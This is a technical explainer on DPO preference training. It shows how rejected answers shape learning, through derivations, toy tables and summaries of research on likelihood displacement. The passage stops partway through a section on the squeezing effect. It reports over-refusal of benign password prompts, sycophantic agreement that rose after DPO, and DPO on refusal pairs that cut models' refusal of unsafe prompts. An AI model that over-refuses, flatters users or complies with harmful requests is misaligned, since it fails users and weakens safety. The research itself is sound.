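# How the choice of rejected examples shapes what preference training teaches a model

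## What is a rejected example, and how does training use it?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers show the model two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjust the model so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The worse answer is the rejected example. It may be one of the model's own mistakes, the output of a much weaker model, a good answer that someone deliberately made worse, or the answer a rater liked less. The training data label which answer is better but don't explain why, so the model can learn from any difference between the two.

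### From imitation to comparison

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for all but the shortest answers, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. They also call π the model's "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

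Once a model has read its huge general corpus, training usually continues with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers gather good answers and raise their probability. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

SFT loss = −E[ log π(y|x) ]

Here E stands for the average over the dataset. Every example is something to imitate, so the dataset can't show the model what to avoid. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about the misconception without asserting it in half of its answers. They also point out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

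A preference pair records such a judgment: a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. To turn judgments into something trainable, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score r, its reward, and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between the scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp r(x,y⁺) / [ exp r(x,y⁺) + exp r(x,y⁻) ] = σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) )

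The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance.

Training uses only the gap between the two answers' scores, so "rejected" is a rank within a pair and a poor guide to absolute quality. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) scored several public preference datasets with one reward model. The rejected answers in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08, higher than the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, which averaged −4.23. The rejected answers in HH-RLHF averaged −8.41. They warn that this comparison between datasets is shaky because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero from one dataset to the next.

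A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ) over the pairs. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximises the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is β (beta) times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly training penalises that difference.

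### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. The trick that Rafailov and colleagues found takes three steps. Write π₀ for the reference model. First, the RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability is π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is hopelessly expensive to compute. Second, solving that equation for the reward gives

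r(x,y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Third, put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers share a prompt, so both carry the same Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a loss that depends only on probabilities anyone can compute:

DPO loss = −E[ log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ) ]

The implicit reward of an answer is β log[ π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ]. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable.

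To see what one pair does to the model, call the difference between the two implicit rewards the margin, m. The loss for the pair is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of m, which is β[ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]. The chain rule multiplies the two:

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

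Training moves the model's parameters in the direction opposite to this gradient, so the first term in the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and the second pushes the probability of the rejected answer down. Both terms are multiplied by the weight σ(−m), which is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

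Some numbers help. Take β = 0.1, a common setting, and write "log-ratio" for log[ π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ].

| Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| −10 | −15 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| +2 | −43 | 4.5 | 0.011 |

Every pair starts in the top row, because the trained model and the reference model are still identical. In the third row, the chosen answer is about seven times as probable as it was at the start and the rejected answer is a twentieth as probable, but the pair still has a weight of 0.38. By the last row, the weight is 0.011 and the pair has almost no effect on training. In an answer of 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −43 takes only a drop of about a fifth in the probability of each token.

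"Ranked right" means right relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference log-probabilities were −100 for the chosen answer and −60 for the rejected one, and training moved them to −98 and −63. These changes match the third row of the table, where the margin is clearly positive, but the model is still far more likely to produce the rejected answer. The fourth row has the same margin and loss as the third even though the chosen answer has become *less* probable, which does happen in real training runs.

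### Where rejected answers come from

Nothing in the loss restricts what y⁻ may be. Take the prompt "My neighbour's wifi has a password. How do I get onto it?" and suppose the chosen answer declines to help with a break-in and suggests asking the neighbour, or using a phone as a hotspot. The rejected answer could come from any of these places:

- The model's own samples. Developers draw several answers, score them and reject the worst. Perhaps four out of five decline and the fifth names a password-cracking tool. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a typical version of the procedure, with β = 0.1: five samples per prompt, and a pair only where the best scores at least 4 and the worst at most 3.
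- Another model, often a weaker one. In the recipe of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family, the "thinking" models learn from pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model with about a fiftieth of the parameters, wrote the rejected one. On the wifi prompt a model that small might muddle the router with the neighbour's computer, repeat itself, and neither help nor decline.
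- People. A rater compares two answers and marks one down. Both may decline, and the loser may just be the one with the lecture about property rights.
- A corrupted text. Somebody, or a program, edits the chosen answer so that "ask your neighbour for the password" becomes "guess your neighbour's password", and leaves every other word alone.
- A prompt that asks for a bad answer. A capable model, told to write a reply that assists the intruder, produces something fluent, well organised and harmful.

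The chosen answer is the same in all five cases. The rejected answer differs from it in harmfulness in the first case, competence in the second, tone in the third, and a couple of words in the fourth. In the fifth, harmfulness is almost the only thing wrong with the rejected answer.

The Olmo 3 developers found that further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning traces made their model worse, but the same kind of traces became useful when each was paired with a much poorer answer. Nearly 12,000 of their 200,000 prompts come from safety datasets. For these too, the chosen answer comes from a large model and the rejected answer from a smaller, less capable one, so the rejected answer isn't necessarily the unsafe one.

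### The intended boundary

The intended boundary is the distinction the designers want the model to learn. For the wifi pair, the intended rule is roughly to decline requests that would wrong somebody and help with the rest. But other rules fit the pair just as well, such as "decline whenever a password comes up" or "suggest a hotspot". DPO cannot favour the intended rule over these, because the distribution that minimises its loss depends only on the reference model and on how often each answer is chosen rather than rejected.

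A harmless prompt about passwords can show which rule the trained model learned. If a user asks, "I forgot the password to my own router. How do I get back in?", a model that learned the intended boundary explains the reset button, while one that learned the rule about passwords refuses. Developers call this over-refusal, and it can come from imitation in SFT as well as from preference pairs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes another open model family, reports refusals of benign prompts and occasional harmful replies to dangerous ones in a publicly available safety dataset meant for SFT. The developers had other models regenerate and check the answers.

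Some unintended lessons are unrelated to the subject of the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often the 7B version of Olmo 3 shows sycophantic agreement, which roughly means siding with the user when the user is wrong. The rate more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. The DPO data included 125,000 big-model, small-model pairs and another 125,000 pairs picked by a GPT judge. Training on the big-model, small-model pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the judged pairs alone. The two sets probably differ in more than their rejected answers, so the comparison doesn't establish that the small model's answers caused the difference, but it does show that the way developers build pairs can change a behaviour they weren't targeting.

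### On-policy is not the same as online

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two pairs of terms that are often confused. Answers are on-policy if the current version of the model in training wrote them, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else: people, other models or, on the paper's strict reading, earlier versions of the same model. Online and offline describe whether the dataset keeps growing with new material during training or stays fixed.

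The original DPO procedure shows why both distinctions matter. Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers from the reference model, collect labels once, and train on the result. This training is offline throughout, but it is on-policy only at the first update, when the trained model and the reference model are still the same, and then drifts off-policy. A team that collected new answers from a competitor's model every day would instead be training online and off-policy.

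Online DPO, as most people use the term, is both online and on-policy. For its small models in *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral samples two answers to each prompt from the current model and uses a reward model to rank them. An answer that loops endlessly loses automatically. Mistral also replaces the hard label with the reward model's estimated probability that each answer is the better one. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) uses the same idea, so if the reward model gives an answer only a 55% chance of being better, the preference for it in training is correspondingly weak.

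### Pairwise training in 2026

Around 2024, DPO was central to open recipes, which usually ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers and Nathan Lambert, who both worked on Olmo, date DPO's decline to January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main focus. Timbers says that among the leading recipes, apart from Olmo 3, "basically everyone else does away with it". Lambert guesses that DPO corrects small flaws a model picks up from imitating other models' outputs, and that labs with a cleaner process have fewer flaws to correct. Timbers suspects that fashion is also part of the reason.

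The September 2026 recipe from Chang and colleagues, which has eight stages and no DPO, is a good example of the newer practice. For the last stage, they took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but did not train on the chosen or rejected answers. They had a reward model score new answers from the model being trained, so that the training signal would act on what that model produces.

Smaller models are still trained on preference pairs. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's preference data and finishes with DPO. Ministral 3's reasoning models are trained with online DPO after reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 team got larger gains from reinforcement learning when they ran DPO first than when they went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning.

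Reinforcement learning also produces rejected examples. The popular method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to one prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a maths problem are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. (The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step that *Olmo 3* leaves out.) If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The model always generates these failures itself, so developers influence them only indirectly, through the prompts and the reward, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset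 requires someone to choose the rejected answers.

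## What does a model learn from the difference between two answers?

The DPO loss compares two answers at a time, but a training set holds many pairs, and the same kind of answer can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. Pan and colleagues worked out the combined result of these comparisons if training runs to completion. In their formula, how often an answer is rejected matters as much as how often it is chosen.

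### The ratio of chosen to rejected

Fix one prompt. Let p⁺(y) be the frequency of answer y among the chosen answers and p⁻(y) its frequency among the rejected ones. Suppose also that whoever builds the pairs draws the two answers independently, so that the chosen answer carries no information about which rejected answer sits next to it. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · [ p⁺(y) / p⁻(y) ]^(1/β)

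The sign ∝ means "proportional to": work out the right-hand side for every answer, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Pan and colleagues prove this with calculus on the whole policy. A shorter route is to look at just two answers, a and b. Because the draws are independent, a appears as chosen over b with frequency p⁺(a)p⁻(b), and b appears as chosen over a with frequency p⁺(b)p⁻(a). Write s(y) for the implicit reward, β log[ π(y)/π₀(y) ]. Together these pairs add the following to the loss:

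−p⁺(a)p⁻(b) log σ( s(a) − s(b) ) − p⁺(b)p⁻(a) log σ( s(b) − s(a) )

This is smallest when the predicted chance that a wins equals the share of comparisons that a does win. In terms of odds,

exp( s(a) − s(b) ) = p⁺(a)p⁻(b) / [ p⁺(b)p⁻(a) ]

Setting s(y) = log[ p⁺(y)/p⁻(y) ] plus any constant satisfies this for every pair of answers at once. This choice minimizes each piece of the loss, and therefore the total. Solving s(y) = β log[ π(y)/π₀(y) ] for π gives the formula.

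Suppose the prompt about the neighbour's wifi has only three possible answers. Answer A suggests asking the neighbour, B declines with a lecture about property rights, and C names a password-cracking tool. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. Two teams use the same chosen answers but different rejected ones.

| | A (ask) | B (lecture) | C (cracking tool) |
|---|---|---|---|
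| Chosen frequency, both teams | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rejected frequency, first team | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ratio, first team | 3 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| **Policy, first team** | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Rejected frequency, second team | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ratio, second team | 6 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| **Policy, second team** | 88% | 7% | 5% |

The first team's model has learned to avoid the cracking tool, but it still lectures about as often as before. The second team's model has mostly learned not to lecture, and is now nearly as likely to help with the break-in as to refuse with a lecture. If both teams wanted their model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, only the first succeeded. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers would have given both teams the same model, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

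Pan and colleagues use the formula to argue that the rejected answers often matter little. If two sets of rejected answers differ only in answers that are rare among the chosen ones, the ratio for those answers is small either way. This is correct, but it doesn't apply to the two teams here, because their rejected answers differ in B, which makes up 30% of the chosen answers.

### What a small beta does

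Pan and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.03 to 0.1. The exponent 1/β is then between about 10 and 33, which changes the example drastically.

| β | First team (A, B, C) | Second team (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64%, 32%, 4% | 88%, 7%, 5% |
| 0.5 | 80%, 20%, 0.2% | 99%, 0.7%, 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.9%, 0.1%, almost 0 | almost 100%, almost 0, almost 0 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises A's lead over B from 2:1 to 1,024:1 for the first team, and from 12:1 to about 62 billion:1 for the second.

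The exponent magnifies accidental differences as much as intended ones. Suppose that 55% of the chosen answers and 50% of the rejected ones contain a bullet list, and that having a list is unrelated to anything else about an answer. Few people reading the dataset would notice that gap, but at the optimum for β = 0.1, a reference model that wrote lists half the time would end up writing them 88% of the time.

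Real training stops well short of these extremes. Pan and colleagues, for example, made two passes over the data at a very low learning rate. So the formula is a better guide to which way training pushes a model than to where the model ends up.

### Running the formula backwards

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, reached a closely related result and solved it for the rejected answers. Suppose the chosen answers are ordinary samples from the reference model and the developers want to end up at a target policy π*. The rejected answers should then come from

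p⁻(y) ∝ π₀(y) · [ π₀(y) / π*(y) ]^β

In the wifi example, chosen answers drawn evenly from A, B and C can produce the first team's policy of 64%, 32% and 4% if the rejected answers are A 4.8% of the time, B 9.5% and C 85.7%. Fine-tuning on those chosen answers alone would not change the model, so everything it learns comes from the choice of rejected answers.

Won and colleagues checked this on a toy policy with one adjustable number per answer. When they drew the pairs according to the formula, DPO converged on the target, while four other preference losses trained on the same data ended up further from it. This is a convincing test of the algebra, but it has little bearing on language models, because nobody knows the target π* in advance and no language model has a separate number for each answer.

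### When the assumptions fail

The most common way of collecting pairs breaks the independence assumption. Developers sample two answers and ask a judge which is better, so whether an answer ends up chosen depends on what it was up against. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, give the condition that replaces the formula. It concerns two answers at a time and needs no assumption about independent draws:

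π(a)/π(b) = [ π₀(a)/π₀(b) ] · [ P(a beats b) / P(b beats a) ]^(1/β)

Suppose pairs are sampled evenly from three answers, A, B and C, and a judge prefers A to B two times in three, B to C nine times in ten, and A to C eighteen times in nineteen. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the true optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%. Applying the ratio formula to the number of times each answer was chosen and rejected gives 71%, 27% and 1% instead. The order is correct, but the probabilities are somewhat off.

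That judge's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, so one score per answer explains all of them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that in such cases the optimum doesn't depend on how often each answer gets sampled, but that this result is fragile. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each three times in four. No policy can satisfy all three conditions, so DPO's optimum is a compromise that depends on which comparisons are common. If the dataset samples all three answers evenly, each gets a third of the probability. If almost every comparison involves A, then C gets 69%, A 23% and B 8%, because C beats A.

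Such cycles can arise when a judge decides one comparison on correctness and the next on brevity. Chen, He and colleagues simulated this using human ratings of real answers, deciding each comparison on one of five qualities picked at random. Of 7,497 sets of four answers, 118 produced cyclic preferences. Because the procedure is artificial, this figure doesn't measure how often real raters' preferences are cyclic. Preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model in less visible ways, without forming a cycle.

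Edited answers break independence more severely. If every rejected answer is a corrupted copy of its own chosen answer, the data determine the ratio between the two answers in each pair but do not constrain the ratio between answers from different pairs.

The ratio formula also requires each answer to appear both as chosen and as rejected. If an answer is sometimes chosen but never rejected, p⁻(y) is zero and the ratio is infinite. This is normal in practice, because answers run to hundreds of tokens and hardly any occurs twice. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, without reaching a minimum at any finite margin. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) illustrates this with a single pair. A policy that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one a probability of 0 minimises the loss, however it distributes the remaining 90%.

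So the formula is useful for real data only if y stands for a kind of answer, such as a lecture or an answer with a bullet list, and the network generalises across answers of each kind.

### The rejected answer as a sample

There is another route to the DPO loss, and on this route a rejected answer doesn't have to be bad. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, start from the problem of fitting a probability distribution to good answers. They treat the chosen answers as draws from the policy that the developers want. To model them, they take some distribution μ that is easy to sample from and reweight each answer by the exponential of its implicit reward:

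p(y) = μ(y) exp s(y) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(y) exp s(y)

Z is a normalising constant. It does the same job as Z(x) in the derivation of DPO, but it is a different sum and doesn't cancel. Fitting the model means making −log p(y⁺) small for the chosen answers. Leaving out a term that training can't change, that is

−s(y⁺) + log Z

The first part rewards a high score for the chosen answer. The second part keeps the model from simply raising every score. But nobody can add up all possible answers, so Chen, Liu and colleagues estimate Z from a few. They draw M answers from μ and average exp s(y) over those answers and the chosen one:

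Z ≈ [ exp s(y⁺) + exp s(y₁) + … + exp s(y_M) ] / (M + 1)

Now take M = 1 and call the single sample y⁻. Dropping the constant log 2, the quantity to minimise becomes

−s(y⁺) + log[ exp s(y⁺) + exp s(y⁻) ] = −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) )

which is the DPO loss for one pair. On this reading, the rejected answer is a sample of size one that stands in for everything else the model might have written. The method belongs to a family called noise contrastive estimation, which retrieval systems use as well.

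Both readings lead to the same optimum. The fit is perfect when p(y) equals p⁺(y), which happens when exp s(y) is proportional to p⁺(y)/μ(y). This is the earlier ratio with μ in place of p⁻.

The sampling view explains why it matters which samples are drawn when there are only a few. The gradient of log Z is an average of ∇s(y) weighted by μ(y) exp s(y), so answers that the model currently scores highly make up most of it. A rejected answer with a low score contributes almost nothing. Suppose all the rejected answers to the wifi prompt are garbled text from a tiny model. Their scores soon fall far below that of the chosen answer, and from then on they hardly affect training. The lecture, which the model still writes a third of the time, is never included in the estimate, so no pair directly lowers its score.

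Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend hard negatives, sampled in proportion to the model's current scores, and report better results with them. Under the ratio formula, however, changing the sampler changes p⁻ and therefore the optimum. A team that switches to hard negatives estimates the gradient better but, unless it corrects for the new sampling, also trains towards a different policy. This may not matter to a team that only wants a higher win rate, but it matters a good deal to one that cares where the boundary ends up.

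### Answers that never appear in the data

Pan and colleagues also prove that if a good answer never appears in the preference data, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. They therefore conclude that a dataset has to include the answers one hopes to see.

The proof adjusts the log-ratio of each answer separately, as if the model were a lookup table with one entry per answer. An answer that appears in no pair does not appear in the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to its entry is zero.

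Even for a table, the theorem needs a small correction, because probabilities have to add up to 1. If there are four equally likely answers, and training raises the score (the logarithm of the unnormalised probability) of one by 1 and lowers the score of another by 1, the other two each drop from 25% to about 20%. Their scores haven't changed, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same.

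The theorem does not hold for a neural network, because all answers depend on the same weights, and a step that changes one answer's probability changes others too. If it did hold, preference training would have no effect on prompts outside the dataset, since the data contain no answers to them.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows how much training on pairs of answers can affect answers that are not in those pairs. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 16,384 pairs whose answers differed in the number of bold section headings. The same model had written all the answers, with instructions to include an exact number of headings, and a program checked the count. The team then counted the headings in the trained model's answers to new prompts.

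| Training | Average number of bold headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |

No training answer in the first DPO run had more than three headings, but the trained model averaged 81 per answer. In one published example, it put nearly every word in bold. The control with equal pairs rules out the extra headings being a mere side effect of DPO, and the reversed pairs show that whether the model learns to use more or fewer headings depends on whether the chosen or the rejected answer has more.

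In this experiment, Geng and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens, so their β values of 5 or 10 are not as large as they seem next to the usual ones. For a 200-token answer, a β of 5 equals 0.025 in the ordinary loss.

### Why training overshoots

A toy model with a single parameter reproduces most of the table. Let n(y) be the number of headings in an answer, and suppose that training can only change one number, w, which makes answers with many headings more or less likely:

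π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( w · n(y) )

The derivative of log π(y) with respect to w is n(y) − n̄, where n(y) is the number of headings in answer y and n̄ is the average number the model currently writes. The model averages 5.9 headings, so for answers with three headings the derivative is 3 − 5.9 = −2.9, and fine-tuning on them lowers w. The model then writes fewer headings, and the derivative approaches zero as the average approaches 3.

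DPO subtracts the same derivative for the rejected answer, which gives (3 − n̄) − (2 − n̄) = 1. The model's own average, n̄, cancels, so the push is towards more headings whether the model starts at one or at fifty. The weight σ(−m) weakens this push as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero or changes sign, and no pair contains an answer that loses for having too many headings. If the pairs are reversed, the push is −1, and if the two answers have the same number of headings, it is 0.

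The toy model gets one row wrong. It predicts that fine-tuning on answers with nine headings would lead to an average of 9, but the actual average was 24.6. Imitation can therefore overshoot too, and some of the 81 may have a cause unrelated to pairs.

Still, the cancellation matters beyond headings, because whatever two answers have in common, including their shared level of quality, tends to drop out of the DPO gradient, and the difference between them remains. The pairs in this experiment fit both the rule "three headings are better than two" and the rule "the more headings the better", and training on a shared parameter produces the second.

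The same mechanism can make a model better than anything in its training data. Geng and colleagues used it to improve an 8-billion-parameter model with answers from two smaller ones. They also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. A student model learns to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a weaker teacher. Whatever the student's current parameters, each step moves them, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' parameters (each scaled to length 1). Since the stronger teacher's parameters are closer to the correct ones, this difference points partly towards the correct parameters, even if both teachers are worse than the student. In their example, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least nine in ten such pairs of teachers improve the student.

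The proof depends on stopping training early enough. The difference between the teachers also contains their mistakes, which in high dimensions are mostly unrelated to the student's own and do little harm at first. If training runs for too many steps, these mistakes build up and the student gets worse again.

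## When one answer is pushed down, which answers become more likely?

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so any probability that training takes from a rejected answer goes to other answers. The chosen answer doesn't always gain, because the DPO loss can improve while both answers lose probability, as long as the rejected one falls by a larger factor. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability during otherwise successful training. The displacement is benign if the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

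### A four-token example

To pick a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and the prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. The model gives "No" a probability of 85% and "Never", "Maybe" and "Yes" 5% each. "No" is the chosen answer and "Never" is the rejected one.

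In a real network, a token's logit is the inner product of the hidden embedding h, a vector that summarises the text so far, and the token's own unembedding vector W. All tokens share h, so a change in h shifts every logit at once. If the logits were independent, a training step would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" by the same amount, and leave the other two unchanged.

In a simplified example, these vectors are single numbers, and W measures how affirmative a token is, with values of −2 for "Never", −1 for "No", 0 for "Maybe" and +1 for "Yes". A fixed offset for each token accounts for the starting probabilities. To widen the lead of "No" over "Never", h must increase, because "No" has the less negative value. Raising h by 2 adds 2 to the logit of "Yes" but subtracts 2 from that of "No" and 4 from that of "Never".

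| Token | Start | Separate logits, each moved by 1 | Linked logits, h raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 85% | 95.1% | 21.5% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Maybe | 5% | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Yes | 5% | 2.1% | 69.0% |

In both of the last two columns, "No" is about 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. The DPO loss is therefore the same for both models, even though one model's answers disagree with the statement and the other's mostly agree with it.

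### From "Never" to "Yes" in real models

Razin and colleagues got this result with actual language models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens and then ran DPO, using a single prompt per run. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

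| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

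Despite its size, the fall from 99% to 3% is harmless, since a "yes" with a space in front of it means the same thing. The smaller fall in the last row is worse. Earlier work had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on interference between many training examples, or on the fine-tuning stage before DPO. Here displacement occurred with only one prompt and one token per answer, with or without the fine-tuning stage.

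The explanation is the one in the toy example. Write d = W(y⁺) − W(y⁻) for the difference between the two unembeddings. If h moves a small step along d, then the change in the log-probability of any token z is proportional to

W(z)·d − Σ π(v) W(v)·d

where the sum runs over all tokens v. A token gains if it points along d more than the average token does. Whatever the chosen and rejected tokens share cancels out of d. "No" and "Never" share their negative meaning, so what remains may have little to do with "No" and may well point towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove a more general version in which the unembeddings change during training as well. In their theorem, the chosen token does worse the larger the inner product W(y⁺)·W(y⁻), and also the more closely other probable tokens line up with d. The theorem describes one instant of training and treats each hidden embedding as freely adjustable,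 which it isn't in a real network.

### Measuring similarity with CHES

For answers of many tokens, the hidden embeddings matter too, since the model computes a new one at every position. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and H⁻ the sum along the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺

With H⁺ = (3, 1), a rejected answer with H⁻ = (3, 2) scores 11 − 10 = 1, and one with H⁻ = (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score should mean more displacement. The formula simplifies the theory, in which each inner product has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 after finding that most were positive.

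To test the CHES score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, then trained on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, and in the sets with low scores the chosen answers became more likely. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. This is a good result, but answer length complicates it. Nearly all the inner products are positive, so a long rejected answer gets a high score partly because its sum has more terms. For their next experiment, the researchers divided by the lengths, which amounts to comparing average embeddings.

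### Training to refuse and getting compliance

In that experiment, Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between answers with the same label. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, solely to make it refuse.

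After preference training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Held-out prompts showed similar drops. The models already refused most of the time before training, so both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Such a pair can't show the model when to refuse and when to comply, but it still makes one refusal less likely, and other refusals resemble that one. Choosing the preferred answer at random in these pairs gave similar results, so how the reward model ranked refusals wasn't the cause. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

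Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, but with more than that the rate fell again. The low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. A team with reliable labels might therefore get much of the benefit by discarding every pair whose answers have the same label, without computing any embeddings.

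Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO usually does this, and many models have behaved better after DPO training. But the experiment used ordinary on-policy pairs, a sensible labelling rule and a model that was already fairly safe, and safety teams often work under these conditions.

### The squeezing effect

A rejected answer can also cause problems when it doesn't resemble the chosen one. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied what happens when training makes an already unlikely answer even less likely.

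The effect comes from the softmax. Lowering the log-probability of one token by gradient descent reduces its logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. The same step raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability, so the most probable of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

Suppose a model has written "You could ask your" and there are four possible next words. A rejected answer from a small, incoherent model continues with "router". The table compares a training step that pushes down "router" with one that pushes down "neighbour", both equally exaggerated.

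| Next word | Start | After pushing down "router" | After pushing down "neighbour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| neighbour | 60% | 70.8% | 45.4% |
| landlord | 25% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| roommate | 10% | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| router | 5% | 1.3% | 5.9% |

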